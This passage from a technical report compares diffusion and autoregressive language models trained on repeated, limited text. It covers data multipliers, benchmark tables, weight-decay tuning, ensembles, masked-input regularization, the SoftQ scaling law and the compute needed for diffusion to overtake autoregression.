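times as much unique text. This figure is a data multiplier: an autoregressive developer would have needed about 160 million unique tokens to match what diffusion achieved with 100 million. It is a rough estimate, since it combines two studies and assumes that both trained their autoregressive models about as well as possible.

The gap also depended on the text used for testing. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the best models on four other collections. Diffusion led by 0.44 nats on WikiText, which contains encyclopedia articles, and by about 0.15 on both a multilingual web corpus and industry documents, but by only 0.03 on simple children's stories.

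### Why the repetition constants exaggerate the difference

Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to their own runs and got a repetition constant, R_D*, of about 494 for diffusion and 31 for autoregression. Elsewhere in the paper they give 513 and 32, apparently from another step of the fitting. In their summary of findings, they compare about 500 for diffusion with the 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues had found for autoregression, which roughly doubles the ratio between the two. The comparison with 31 is fairer because both numbers come from the same set of experiments.

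The table shows what the formula gives for each constant. Every entry is effective data as a multiple of U.

| Epochs | R_D* = 15 (autoregressive, Muennighoff) | R_D* = 31 (autoregressive, Prabhudesai) | R_D* = 494 (diffusion, Prabhudesai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 15 | 23 | 38 |
| 100 | 16 | 31 | 91 |
| 500 | 16 | 32 | 315 |
| No limit | 16 | 32 | 495 |

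The constant hardly matters at four epochs, and the difference is still small at ten. A developer who plans to train on the web only a handful of times would lose little by staying with autoregression. Diffusion's slower decay becomes important only after dozens of passes. At 100 epochs, diffusion retains 91% of the value of the same number of fresh tokens, which is the basis for the claim that repeated text is almost as good as new for up to 100 epochs. The claim rests partly on extrapolation, because Prabhudesai and colleagues used the fitted formula to extend the training curves to larger compute budgets. But they also held compute fixed and replaced fresh text with repeats, and the diffusion models' loss curves almost coincided, which is direct evidence for the claim.

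A diffusion model learns as much from 100 passes over U tokens as it would from one pass over 91U fresh tokens. For an autoregressive model, the equivalent is 31U fresh tokens. But a diffusion model learns much less from each fresh token, as illustrated by its loss of 10.65 after one pass, compared with 7.07 for the autoregressive model. The ratio of 91 to 31 therefore doesn't mean that diffusion gets three times as much out of the text.

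The earlier estimate that diffusion needs 16 times as much compute came from single-pass studies that enlarged the model and the training set together, so it means about four times as many parameters and four times as much text. If a diffusion model needs four fresh tokens to learn what an autoregressive model learns from one, then at 100 epochs diffusion's 91U is equivalent to only about 23U for an autoregressive model, and diffusion is still behind. At 500 epochs its 315U is equivalent to 79U, well above the autoregressive ceiling of 32U. The factor of four is an assumption and may change with the amount of text, but the example shows how diffusion models can have a far higher repetition constant and still need hundreds of epochs to show an advantage.

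Prabhudesai and colleagues interpreted the earlier studies differently. Because those studies increased model size and unique text together, they could not show whether diffusion models lacked compute or data. A diffusion model can apparently make up much of its deficit by rereading the same text, so it needs more training but not necessarily more text. This is the strongest argument that diffusion could postpone the shortage of text, and the repetition constants support it.

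The autoregressive constant is also less certain than the diffusion one. The formula explained 98% of the variation in loss among the diffusion models but only 76% among the autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the better fit to the diffusion models not overfitting. When a model overfits, its loss starts to rise, but the formula can only produce a curve that flattens out, so the R_D* fitted to the autoregressive models is approximate.

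*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate scaling law for diffusion models to predict how many epochs a model can train for before its performance degrades. The law gives the loss as a function of epochs, parameters and unique tokens.

### Test scores of the small models

A lower loss is useful only if the model also does better at tasks. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore ran nine standard tests on the best models from the experiments with 100 million tokens, and on another pair trained on 500 million. The larger diffusion model had 2.3 billion parameters and trained for 130 epochs. It was still improving when the researchers ran out of compute and stopped training. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

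| Test | Random guessing | Autoregressive, 100M | Diffusion, 100M | Autoregressive, 500M | Diffusion, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25.0 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 50.0 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 50.0 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25.0 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 35.3 |
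| PiQA (everyday physics) | 50.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 25.0 | 25.3 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.0 | 58.1 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 79.1 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 0.0 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 22.3 |

Diffusion scored higher on eight of the nine tests when the models were trained on 100 million tokens, and on seven when they were trained on 500 million. Autoregression was slightly ahead on PiQA with both datasets and led on COPA by about two points with the larger one. Some of diffusion's wins mean little. On BoolQ, for example, both of the smaller models did worse than random guessing.

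The table also provides a check on the data multiplier, because the second autoregressive model had five times as much unique text as the first diffusion model. The diffusion model trained on 100 million unique tokens matched or beat the autoregressive model trained on 500 million in four tests: RACE, SciQ, Lambada and, by a negligible margin, WinoGrande. It fell short in the other five. The same logarithmic interpolation as before gives a multiplier of about 2.6 on HellaSwag and about 1.5 on ARC-Easy. The savings in text therefore vary too much between tests for one number to summarize them well, ranging from nothing on PiQA to about fivefold on Lambada.

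### Half a billion tokens against 1.5 billion

Ni and colleagues worked with larger datasets and measured the saving more directly. They trained autoregressive and diffusion models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens each, and varied the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. The number of passes over the text therefore ranged from 192 for the smallest dataset to one for the largest. By the 6ND rule, all the models used about the same compute.

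The diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as the autoregressive model with 1.5 billion. The claim that diffusion triples the value of text comes from this comparison. The diffusion model was still improving after the autoregressive model had stopped, so longer training might have produced a higher multiplier.

However, the threefold gain was measured at only one dataset size, near the bottom of the range tested. With more unique text, diffusion took longer to overtake autoregression, and above 1.5 billion unique tokens it did not overtake it within the 96 billion tokens of training. In an October 2025 draft, Ni and colleagues describe the threefold gain as holding "in our setting". Their later version drops those words from its summary of the result, but the qualification is still needed because the usable part of the indexed web is about 200,000 times as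 large as the dataset on which the diffusion model achieved the gain.

In the same experiment, an autoregressive model that read 10 billion tokens about ten times did only slightly worse than one that read 96 billion fresh tokens once. Ni and colleagues note that this is more repetition than the four epochs Muennighoff and colleagues found nearly harmless, and suggest that developers of autoregressive models may be underusing the text they already have. If so, developers could postpone the shortage somewhat without changing their training objective, and diffusion would have to be judged by how much further delay it adds.

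### Model size, sparsity and text quality

Ni and colleagues then fixed the text at 1 billion unique tokens and 96 epochs and changed other conditions one at a time. When they increased model size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, the larger autoregressive models did worse because they overfitted sooner. The larger diffusion models did better and overtook the autoregressive models earlier in training. Even the smallest diffusion model outperformed every autoregressive model.

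The larger autoregressive models declined partly because they had so little text. For 1 billion unique tokens, the compute-optimal size is about 50 million parameters, so the models in this experiment were 20 to 160 times that size. Muennighoff and colleagues had found the lowest loss at roughly 20 to 60 times the compute-optimal size, and a developer training an autoregressive model on so little text would have had no reason to build the 8-billion-parameter one. The fairest comparison is between the best model of each kind, and diffusion still wins it, but by a smaller margin than at 8 billion parameters.

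Several of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, so results for this design are relevant to current practice. Ni and colleagues trained mixtures with 8 billion parameters, of which 1 billion were active for each token, and compared them with ordinary models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The autoregressive mixture did worse than both ordinary autoregressive models, apparently because extra parameters without extra computation per token make heavy repetition more harmful. The diffusion mixture generally scored between the two ordinary diffusion models, and its extra parameters helped most on tests of knowledge. A developer who wanted to keep using mixtures of experts and train on the same text a hundred times would therefore have another reason to consider diffusion.

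Better text had the opposite effect. Ni and colleagues prepared low-, medium- and high-quality samples from the same web corpus and trained both kinds of model on 1 billion tokens of each. Both improved considerably with quality, but the autoregressive models improved more, and diffusion overtook them slightly later. The effect was small, but it matters for the data wall because developers expect to run out of filtered web text. An experiment on lightly filtered text may overstate how soon diffusion would pull ahead on a carefully filtered collection.

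### Longer runs

Ni and colleagues used the 150-epoch run on 10 billion tokens of code to test whether diffusion would also overtake autoregression on a larger dataset. They trained one model of each kind, both with 1.7 billion parameters, and set aside 1 billion of the tokens for the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls. They chose code because its supply is limited, and 10 billion tokens is a realistic amount of good text for some programming languages.

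Diffusion overtook autoregression early on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and on a stricter version of it. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the two models were level only near the end of training. Ni and colleagues suspect that the test format explains the difference, because they showed the models three worked examples before each MBPP problem and none before the HumanEval problems, but this has not been tested separately. Judged by HumanEval alone, 150 epochs were barely enough for diffusion to catch up, whereas MBPP suggests a clear advantage. The diffusion model was still improving when training ended.

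Ni and colleagues also write that their diffusion model matched leading autoregressive code models that had trained on trillions of unique tokens. This would imply a data multiplier of over a hundred if the comparison were as well controlled as the one between their own two models. But the developers of those code models used different text, model sizes and training methods, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from diffusion.

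In the most extreme run, a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 billion tokens of ordinary web text for 480 epochs. It scored about 56% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the plausible continuation of a passage, and 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The autoregressive model scored 41% and 29%. Random guessing gives 25% on both tests, so the diffusion model's margin over chance was roughly twice the autoregressive model's, though it was only eight points on MMLU. Rereading a small dataset helped the model choose plausible continuations, but it could not supply facts that the dataset did not contain.

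### Overfitting and what it does to test scores

Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no overfitting in their diffusion models, but they claimed this only within their compute budget. Their finding is therefore compatible with that of Ni and colleagues, who did see overfitting when they trained models of several sizes for up to 1,000 epochs. Larger models overfit earlier, and more unique text delayed overfitting. Together, the two findings suggest that the repetition constant of 494 should not be used to predict what happens over many hundreds of epochs, especially for large models.

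It is less clear when overfitting starts to do harm. Ni and colleagues examined an autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters that was trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion unique tokens. Its validation loss began to rise partway through training, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. These tests count the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice, so the score depends only on the differences in loss between answers. Suppose the correct answer has a loss of 10 and the wrong one 11, and after more training the losses are 13 and 16. The model has become worse at predicting both answers, but the gap in favor of the correct one has grown from 1 to 3. Ni and colleagues found this pattern in the model's actual losses, both on text similar to its training data and on different text.

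This finding weakens part of the case for diffusion. If autoregressive models keep getting better at tasks after their validation loss starts to rise, stopping at the epoch with the lowest loss is too early, and a repetition constant fitted to losses understates what the models gain from further passes. The same caution applies to diffusion models, but they overfit much later, so the correction would mostly raise the estimate for autoregressive models. Ni and colleagues still found diffusion ahead on the tests themselves, so their threefold figure is better evidence of practical value than the ratio of the repetition constants.

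Multiple-choice tests cover only part of what people use language models for. For written answers, Ni and colleagues could only suggest that overconfidence about unimportant tokens does little damage, though their autoregressive code model kept its test scores for some time after its validation loss began to rise. They also acknowledge that gains on tests may not carry over to long tasks or to using software tools. Heavy repetition also adds a risk that, if a test question has slipped into the training text, a model that makes 480 passes will train on it 480 times and may memorize the answer. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend stricter checks for duplicates and private information when developers reuse text this heavily.

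### A dispute over the comparison

The two research groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time but disagree about each other's methods. Jinjie Ni, the larger study's first author, wrote in a blog that the work of Prabhudesai and colleagues had four problems: the formulation of the diffusion loss, the metrics for comparing the two families, the settings for the autoregressive models, and the form of the scaling law.

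Some of these objections matter more than others here. The loss in Prabhudesai and colleagues' paper has the same 1/r weighting that Ni's group used. Comparing an upper bound with an exact loss is a flaw in the metrics, but it puts diffusion at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why diffusion came out ahead. The objection to the scaling law is justified insofar as the formula can't represent overfitting, which is another reason not to rely on the repetition constants. None of this would change the best measured losses of 3.55 and 3.71.

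The objection to the settings is more serious and applies to both studies. Each group used the same training settings for both families and argued that this favored autoregression, because researchers had tuned such settings for autoregressive models. But most of that tuning was for models that read their text once or a few times. A model that reads the same text fifty times needs much stronger protection against memorization. Both groups tried adding noise to the autoregressive models' training, and diffusion stayed ahead, but neither reported a search for the best weight decay. Their autoregressive models overfitted, so better tuning might have let them learn more from the same text, which would have reduced the data multiplier of three.

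## Does the advantage survive a well-tuned autoregressive baseline?

Both main studies of diffusion on repeated text trained every model with a weight decay of 0.1, a value developers have copied since OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in 2020. If stronger weight decay would have kept the autoregressive models from overfitting, some of diffusion's advantage came from poor tuning of the autoregressive baseline.

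The two groups argue in their defense that shared settings favor autoregression. This has some merit, because Prabhudesai and colleagues took their settings from Muennighoff and colleagues, who had also trained autoregressive models on repeated text. But Muennighoff and colleagues varied the number of epochs and left weight decay at 0.1, so their work doesn't show that 0.1 is a good value for fifty epochs. Giving both kinds of model the same settings also doesn't ensure that each performs as well as it can.

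### How far regularization takes an autoregressive model

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran the first thorough test of stronger regularization, without using diffusion. They asked how good an autoregressive model can get when text is limited and compute is not. They noted that none of the recent work on data-efficient training, including the two diffusion studies, had tuned regularization.

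Weight decay acts at every training step. In its simplest form, the program updates each weight w as follows:

new w = w − η × (g + λ × w)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the weight, η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay. The last term shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ at each step. Common patterns recur many times in each epoch, so training repeatedly restores the weights that encode them, but it restores the weights that encode the wording of a single page only once. A larger λ therefore hinders memorizing pages more than it hinders learning patterns.

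Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens from DCLM, a large public collection of web text. For their baseline, they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs at each model size but kept the usual weight decay. The best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay as well, changing one setting at a time until no further change in either direction helped. The best values were 8 to 32 times the usual one:

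| Parameters | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. The loss followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters, so the estimated lowest loss for a single model, however large, is 3.43. To find how much more text the baseline would need to reach that loss, Kim and colleagues also trained it on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They estimated that it would need 2.29 times as much.

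They got more out of the same text with ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately, with different random starting points, whose predictions are combined. The ensemble averages the models' log-probabilities. If two models give the correct token probabilities of 1/10 and 1/40, the ensemble gives it about 1/20, before a rescaling that makes all the probabilities add up to one. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The data multipliers, all relative to the baseline with ordinary weight decay, were:

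| Method | Best models actually trained | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The figure of 5.17 is for an infinite number of infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues obtained it by fitting one curve to the limits of several others, each fitted to four or five points. The figure of 3.75 comes from five models with 1.4 billion parameters and is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

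Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one, removes most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The best single model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32, and the distilled model 3.36. The distilled model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit at an eighth of its size. They also trained a new 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by a single model of the same size, and the new model performed better than the one that generated the text.

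The improvements carried over to three benchmarks, where the best ensemble outscored the best model with ordinary weight decay by 9% on average. However, when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, ensembles helped but strong weight decay did not.

The threefold gain Ni and colleagues found for diffusion falls between 2.09 and 3.75, but the figures have different baselines. Ni and colleagues compared models of one fixed size, while the baseline for the other two figures used whichever size and number of epochs worked best. Testing whether diffusion still adds anything required training both kinds of model on the same text with strong weight decay.

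### The direct comparison

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using 100 million unique tokens from DCLM. They trained models of three sizes, first with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and then with a much higher one. For the autoregressive models, they searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs. For the diffusion models, they used the weight decay that had worked best for the autoregressive models and took the other settings from Prabhudesai and colleagues. The table gives the validation losses.

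| | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

The first two rows reproduce the original finding, with diffusion ahead at every size. In the last two rows, the autoregressive models are ahead. Tuning lowered the autoregressive loss by about 0.46 nats at each size and the diffusion loss by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.29. Xu and colleagues concluded that the gap in the earlier studies arose largely because the autoregressive models were insufficiently regularized.

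Weight decay probably accounts for most of the 0.46, since strong weight decay doubled the value of Kim and colleagues' text even though they had already tuned the learning rate in their baseline. It may not account for all of it, because the tuned autoregressive models here also had learning rates at least five times higher.

The diffusion models also needed regularization. With a weight decay of 0.1, the largest one reached its lowest loss at epoch 141 of 500. This agrees with Ni and colleagues' finding that larger diffusion models overfit earlier.

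Xu and colleagues call the tuned models comparable. The diffusion loss is an upper bound, so diffusion could be tied or slightly ahead at 257 million parameters despite a reported deficit of 0.06 nats. The deficit also shrank from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models grew, and they trained no diffusion model larger than 664 million parameters. The comparison slightly favored diffusion because they recorded its lowest loss at any epoch but only the final loss of the autoregressive models. Diffusion also had up to 500 epochs to reach these losses, or 800 for the smallest model, while the tuned autoregressive models needed 16 or 32.

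### Adding masked inputs to autoregressive training

Diffusion held up much better than autoregression when weight decay was weak, which suggests that hiding tokens is itself a form of regularization. Xu and colleagues tested whether an autoregressive model could use it too. In their method, masked-input regularization, the model trains on an intact copy of each sequence and a copy with random gaps:

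Loss = loss on the intact copy + 0.4 × loss on the masked copy

The model predicts the next token from left to right in both copies. From "The ferry left before the storm", it might predict "before" once from "The ferry left" and once from "The □ left". The share of hidden tokens varies at random between zero and one half. Each training step takes about twice as much computation, but the finished model works like any other autoregressive model and takes no more computation to run.

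The effect was consistent but small. With 100 million unique tokens, the improvement, averaged over five runs, grew from 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 nats for one with 1.4 billion. Loss also fell on computer code, where Xu and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for ordinary text.

They also tested the 1.4-billion-parameter models on standard tasks and reported a gain of 10.2 points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The model without masked inputs scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the one with them scored 55%, so the gain is weak evidence of better reading ability. On SciQ, the gain was 2.2 points, and each score had a standard error of about 1.6 points. The lower loss is better evidence that the method works.

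Xu and colleagues estimate that masking inputs helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text when 200 to 400 million tokens are available, but only 1.06 times as much when 100 million are. These gains are in addition to the gain from strong weight decay. The estimates depend on a formula for converting losses into amounts of text, and the usual formula turned out to be unsuitable.

### Why a shortage of text costs larger models more

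The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds one term for model size and another for the amount of text. Cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million changes only the second term, so the formula predicts the same increase in loss for small and large models. Xu and colleagues tuned autoregressive models of five sizes on four amounts of text and found that the increase is larger for larger models. This makes sense because a small model can't absorb all the information in 400 million tokens, so removing some of it does little harm.

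They proposed a formula called SoftQ, in which the two shortages interact:

L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

As before, N is the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. E is the loss that remains with unlimited text and an unlimited model, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because the exponent outside the parentheses is only about 0.18, the loss rises steeply when the sum inside is small and flattens out as the sum grows. For a small model, A/N^ρ keeps the sum large however much text there is, so changing U has little effect. As the model gets larger, that term approaches zero and the loss comes to depend mainly on U.

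With the fitted constants, cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million tokens raises the loss of a 72-million-parameter model by 0.26 nats, from 3.34 to 3.60. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the increase is 0.44 nats, from 2.90 to 3.34. An additive formula would give the same increase for both models.

SoftQ also predicted losses more accurately. Xu and colleagues fitted several formulas to the results for 100 to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 nats for SoftQ and 0.031 for the additive formula. SoftQ was again the most accurate on Kim and colleagues' published results.

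The data multiplier depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. With 300 million tokens, masked inputs are worth 1.28 times as much text according to SoftQ, 1.17 times according to the additive formula, and 1.55 times according to the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. Fitting that last formula to the tuned models also gave a repetition constant, R_D*, of 0.024, compared with the 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues had found. The constant is probably so low because Xu and colleagues had first fitted the formula's other constants to models already trained for many epochs, which left almost nothing for R_D* to explain. It therefore shouldn't be taken literally to mean that rereading is worthless.

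The data multiplier estimated with SoftQ also depends on how close the reported diffusion loss is to the true loss. Suppose the reported loss of the 664-million-parameter diffusion model is 0.15 nats too high, about the excess that Ivanov and colleagues measured in small models that fill blocks of four tokens. Diffusion would then lead the tuned autoregressive model by about 0.13 nats, which corresponds to a data multiplier of roughly 1.5 under SoftQ. If the reported loss is accurate, the multiplier is slightly below 1. The tuned comparison therefore doesn't prove that diffusion saves no text, but it makes a threefold saving unlikely at this scale.

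SoftQ is not reliable enough to extend to the whole web. Xu and colleagues fitted its five constants to only 20 results. One of those constants, E, is the loss that no amount of text or parameters can remove. It is 0.31 nats in their fit but 2.44 when the same formula is fitted to the results of Kim and colleagues, even though both groups took their text from DCLM. The general pattern, that a shortage of text harms larger models more, is better supported than the constants. If it holds, experiments on small models may underestimate the value of any method that saves text, whether diffusion or weight decay.

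### Why the ablations disagree

Several groups have run ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time, to identify which part of diffusion training protects against overfitting. They came to different conclusions.

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the protection to the variety of token orders. Adding noise by hiding input tokens or randomly dropping connections in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, did not help their autoregressive models. Training an autoregressive model on 16 token orders instead of one nearly closed the gap to diffusion. Ni and colleagues found that noise did help autoregressive models, but not enough to match diffusion models.

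In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute the protection to the hidden tokens. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion unique tokens. One model received masked sequences, as a diffusion model does, but predicted the next token from left to right. They also tried dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's internal signals at each training step, and a higher weight decay. The table gives average scores on six tests.

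| Training method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive with masked inputs | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the MLP layers | 51.3 |

The MLP layers process each token separately. With masked inputs alone, autoregression matched diffusion, and with either of the two ordinary remedies it did better. Gao and colleagues do not report a diffusion model with the same remedies, so the last two rows compare regularized autoregression with diffusion at its default settings. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that those remedies would have improved diffusion too.

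Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, looked for ways to give an autoregressive model some of the variety of diffusion training without changing its design. Their model had 150 million parameters and trained on 75 million tokens. They tested masking, replacing tokens with random ones, reversing half of the sequences, and sometimes asking the model to predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. These are some of their results:

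| Change to training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict further ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% and predict further ahead | 3.995 | 44 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement worked better than masking, perhaps because the model has to work out which tokens are wrong, whereas masks mark the gaps. Some of the changes interfered with each other. Predicting several places ahead requires reliable context, and replacing 15% of the tokens damaged that context so much that combining the two was barely better than making neither change. Replacing 5% contributed to the best result. Chen and colleagues found that all the changes they tested on tasks raised the average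 score, but by at most 2.3 points, and several individual scores were close to chance.

The conditions of the four studies with the most detailed settings differ considerably:

| Study | Unique tokens | Weight decay for autoregression | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 25–100 million | 0.1 | Lowest validation loss |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 billion | 0.1, or 0.3 and 0.5 in separate tests | Test scores and loss over 120 epochs |
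| Chen and colleagues | 75 million | 0.033 | Lowest validation loss |
| Xu and colleagues | 100–400 million | 0.1–3.2, tuned for each model | Final validation loss |

Weight decay probably explains the largest differences. Chen and colleagues used a third of the usual value, so their baseline had little protection against memorization, and almost any disturbance of the text improved it. Xu and colleagues found that the best weight decay for a model of nearly the same size, trained on slightly more text, was 0.8, which is 24 times the value Chen and colleagues used. After that tuning, masked inputs lowered the model's loss by only 0.003 nats. Random replacement or reversed sequences might still help a well-tuned model, but the reduction in loss from 4.015 to 3.805 can't be added to the gain from weight decay, because both work by reducing overfitting.

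Gao and colleagues found that masking 10% of the tokens did not prevent overfitting, while masking 30% or 50% did. Drawing a random masking rate from 0 to 100% for each sequence gave a higher loss at first but the fastest improvement later. A researcher who tried only light masking, or stopped training early, could reasonably have concluded that masking does not work.

The groups disagree partly because they measured success differently. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, dropout in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but barely changed the test scores. The validation loss of their ordinary autoregressive model began to rise around epoch 28, but its test scores did not fall until around epoch 84. A comparison at epoch 120 therefore includes 36 epochs of decline that a developer could have avoided by stopping earlier. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem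 by comparing each model at its best epoch.

The amount of text per parameter may explain why dropout worked so well for Gao and colleagues. Xu and colleagues applied 10% dropout to all their models, including the ones that overfitted at a weight decay of 0.1. Their 257-million-parameter model had 0.4 unique tokens per parameter, while Gao and colleagues' model had five. Mild dropout may be enough at five tokens per parameter but far too weak at 0.4.

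The results on token order don't contradict those on masking. Chen and colleagues found that reversing half the sequences, which gives a model two orders instead of one, helped as much as masking 15% of the tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that more orders can help more, but they tested 16 orders on models with a weight decay of 0.1. None of these studies combined many orders with tuned weight decay, so varied orders could be the part of diffusion that gives a benefit strong weight decay can't, or they could give the same benefit.

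### What tuning diffusion might change

In the direct comparison, Xu and colleagues put diffusion at a disadvantage by tuning it less thoroughly than the autoregressive model. For the autoregressive model, which had 257 million parameters, they searched a grid of 27 combinations of epochs, weight decay and learning rate. For the diffusion model, they used a single high value of weight decay taken from that search.

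Even that value had a weaker effect on diffusion than on autoregression, because each step shrinks the weights by the product of weight decay and learning rate. The autoregressive model had a weight decay of 1.6 and a peak learning rate of 0.001, so each step at the peak shrank its weights by 0.16%. At that rate, a weight that training did nothing to restore would lose almost half its value in an epoch of about 380 steps. The diffusion model had the same weight decay but a learning rate of 0.0002 and half as many steps per epoch, so the same weight would lose about 6%. That may be the right amount for a model that makes hundreds of passes over its data, or it may be far too little. A proper search could lower the diffusion loss further, and at 664 million parameters an improvement of just over 0.02 nats would put diffusion ahead.

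The difficulty of tuning is also an argument for diffusion. A developer can't repeat the largest training run 27 times to find the best settings, and Xu and colleagues leave a method for transferring settings from small models to large ones to future work. With ordinary weight decay, diffusion still reached 3.60, while autoregression reached 3.88. If good settings for heavy repetition are hard to predict, a training objective that tolerates poor ones would be useful. A developer could also combine the remedies, for example by training ensembles of diffusion models. Kim and colleagues hoped that their gains would add to those from other methods, but they did not test diffusion.

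Scale is the larger uncertainty. The direct comparison used 100 million unique tokens, while DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion, over 300,000 times as many. Gao and colleagues used 3 billion, which is still less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek's total. Kim and colleagues found similar data multipliers for their methods from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. They predict that the multipliers will persist with more text, but they are extrapolating from curves fitted to an eightfold range.

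Overfitting may also be a smaller problem at larger scale. All the models in the direct comparison had more parameters than unique tokens, which makes memorization easy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 20 tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters. At that ratio, a few epochs may cause so little overfitting that neither diffusion nor strong weight decay would help much. Developers would see the gains measured in these experiments only if they trained much larger models on the same text or trained for many more epochs, and both require far more compute.

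## How much compute would diffusion need to pay off at web scale?

In the small experiments, diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones only after much longer training. Whether this is feasible on the whole web depends on how fast the extra compute grows with the amount of text. Prabhudesai and colleagues derived a formula for this growth, which at web scale gives compute requirements far beyond any planned training run. Longer experiments suggest lower requirements, though probably still too high for the largest training sets.

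### The crossover law

The crossover is the training compute beyond which diffusion beats autoregression on a fixed set of unique tokens. To find it, Prabhudesai and colleagues took the loss formulas they had fitted to the two kinds of model and calculated, for each amount of text, the compute at which both give the same loss. The results lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀ U = 0.460 × log₁₀ C − 1.050

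U is the number of unique tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. Solving for C gives

C ≈ 192 × U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, log₁₀ C is (8 + 1.050) / 0.460, or 19.67, so the crossover is at 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The best autoregressive model on that much text used 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and further training made its loss worse. A developer would therefore need about 11 times as much compute to match it with diffusion.

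Doubling the text raises the crossover compute 4.5-fold, while the compute for one compute-optimal autoregressive pass, 0.3U², rises only fourfold. Each tenfold increase in text therefore multiplies the ratio of crossover compute to single-pass compute by about 1.5.

| Unique tokens | Compute at the crossover (FLOP) | One compute-optimal autoregressive pass (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |
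| 10 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 35,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²³ | 78,000 |
| 15 trillion | 8.4 × 10³⁰ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 125,000 |
| 100 trillion | 5.2 × 10³² | 3 × 10²⁷ | 170,000 |

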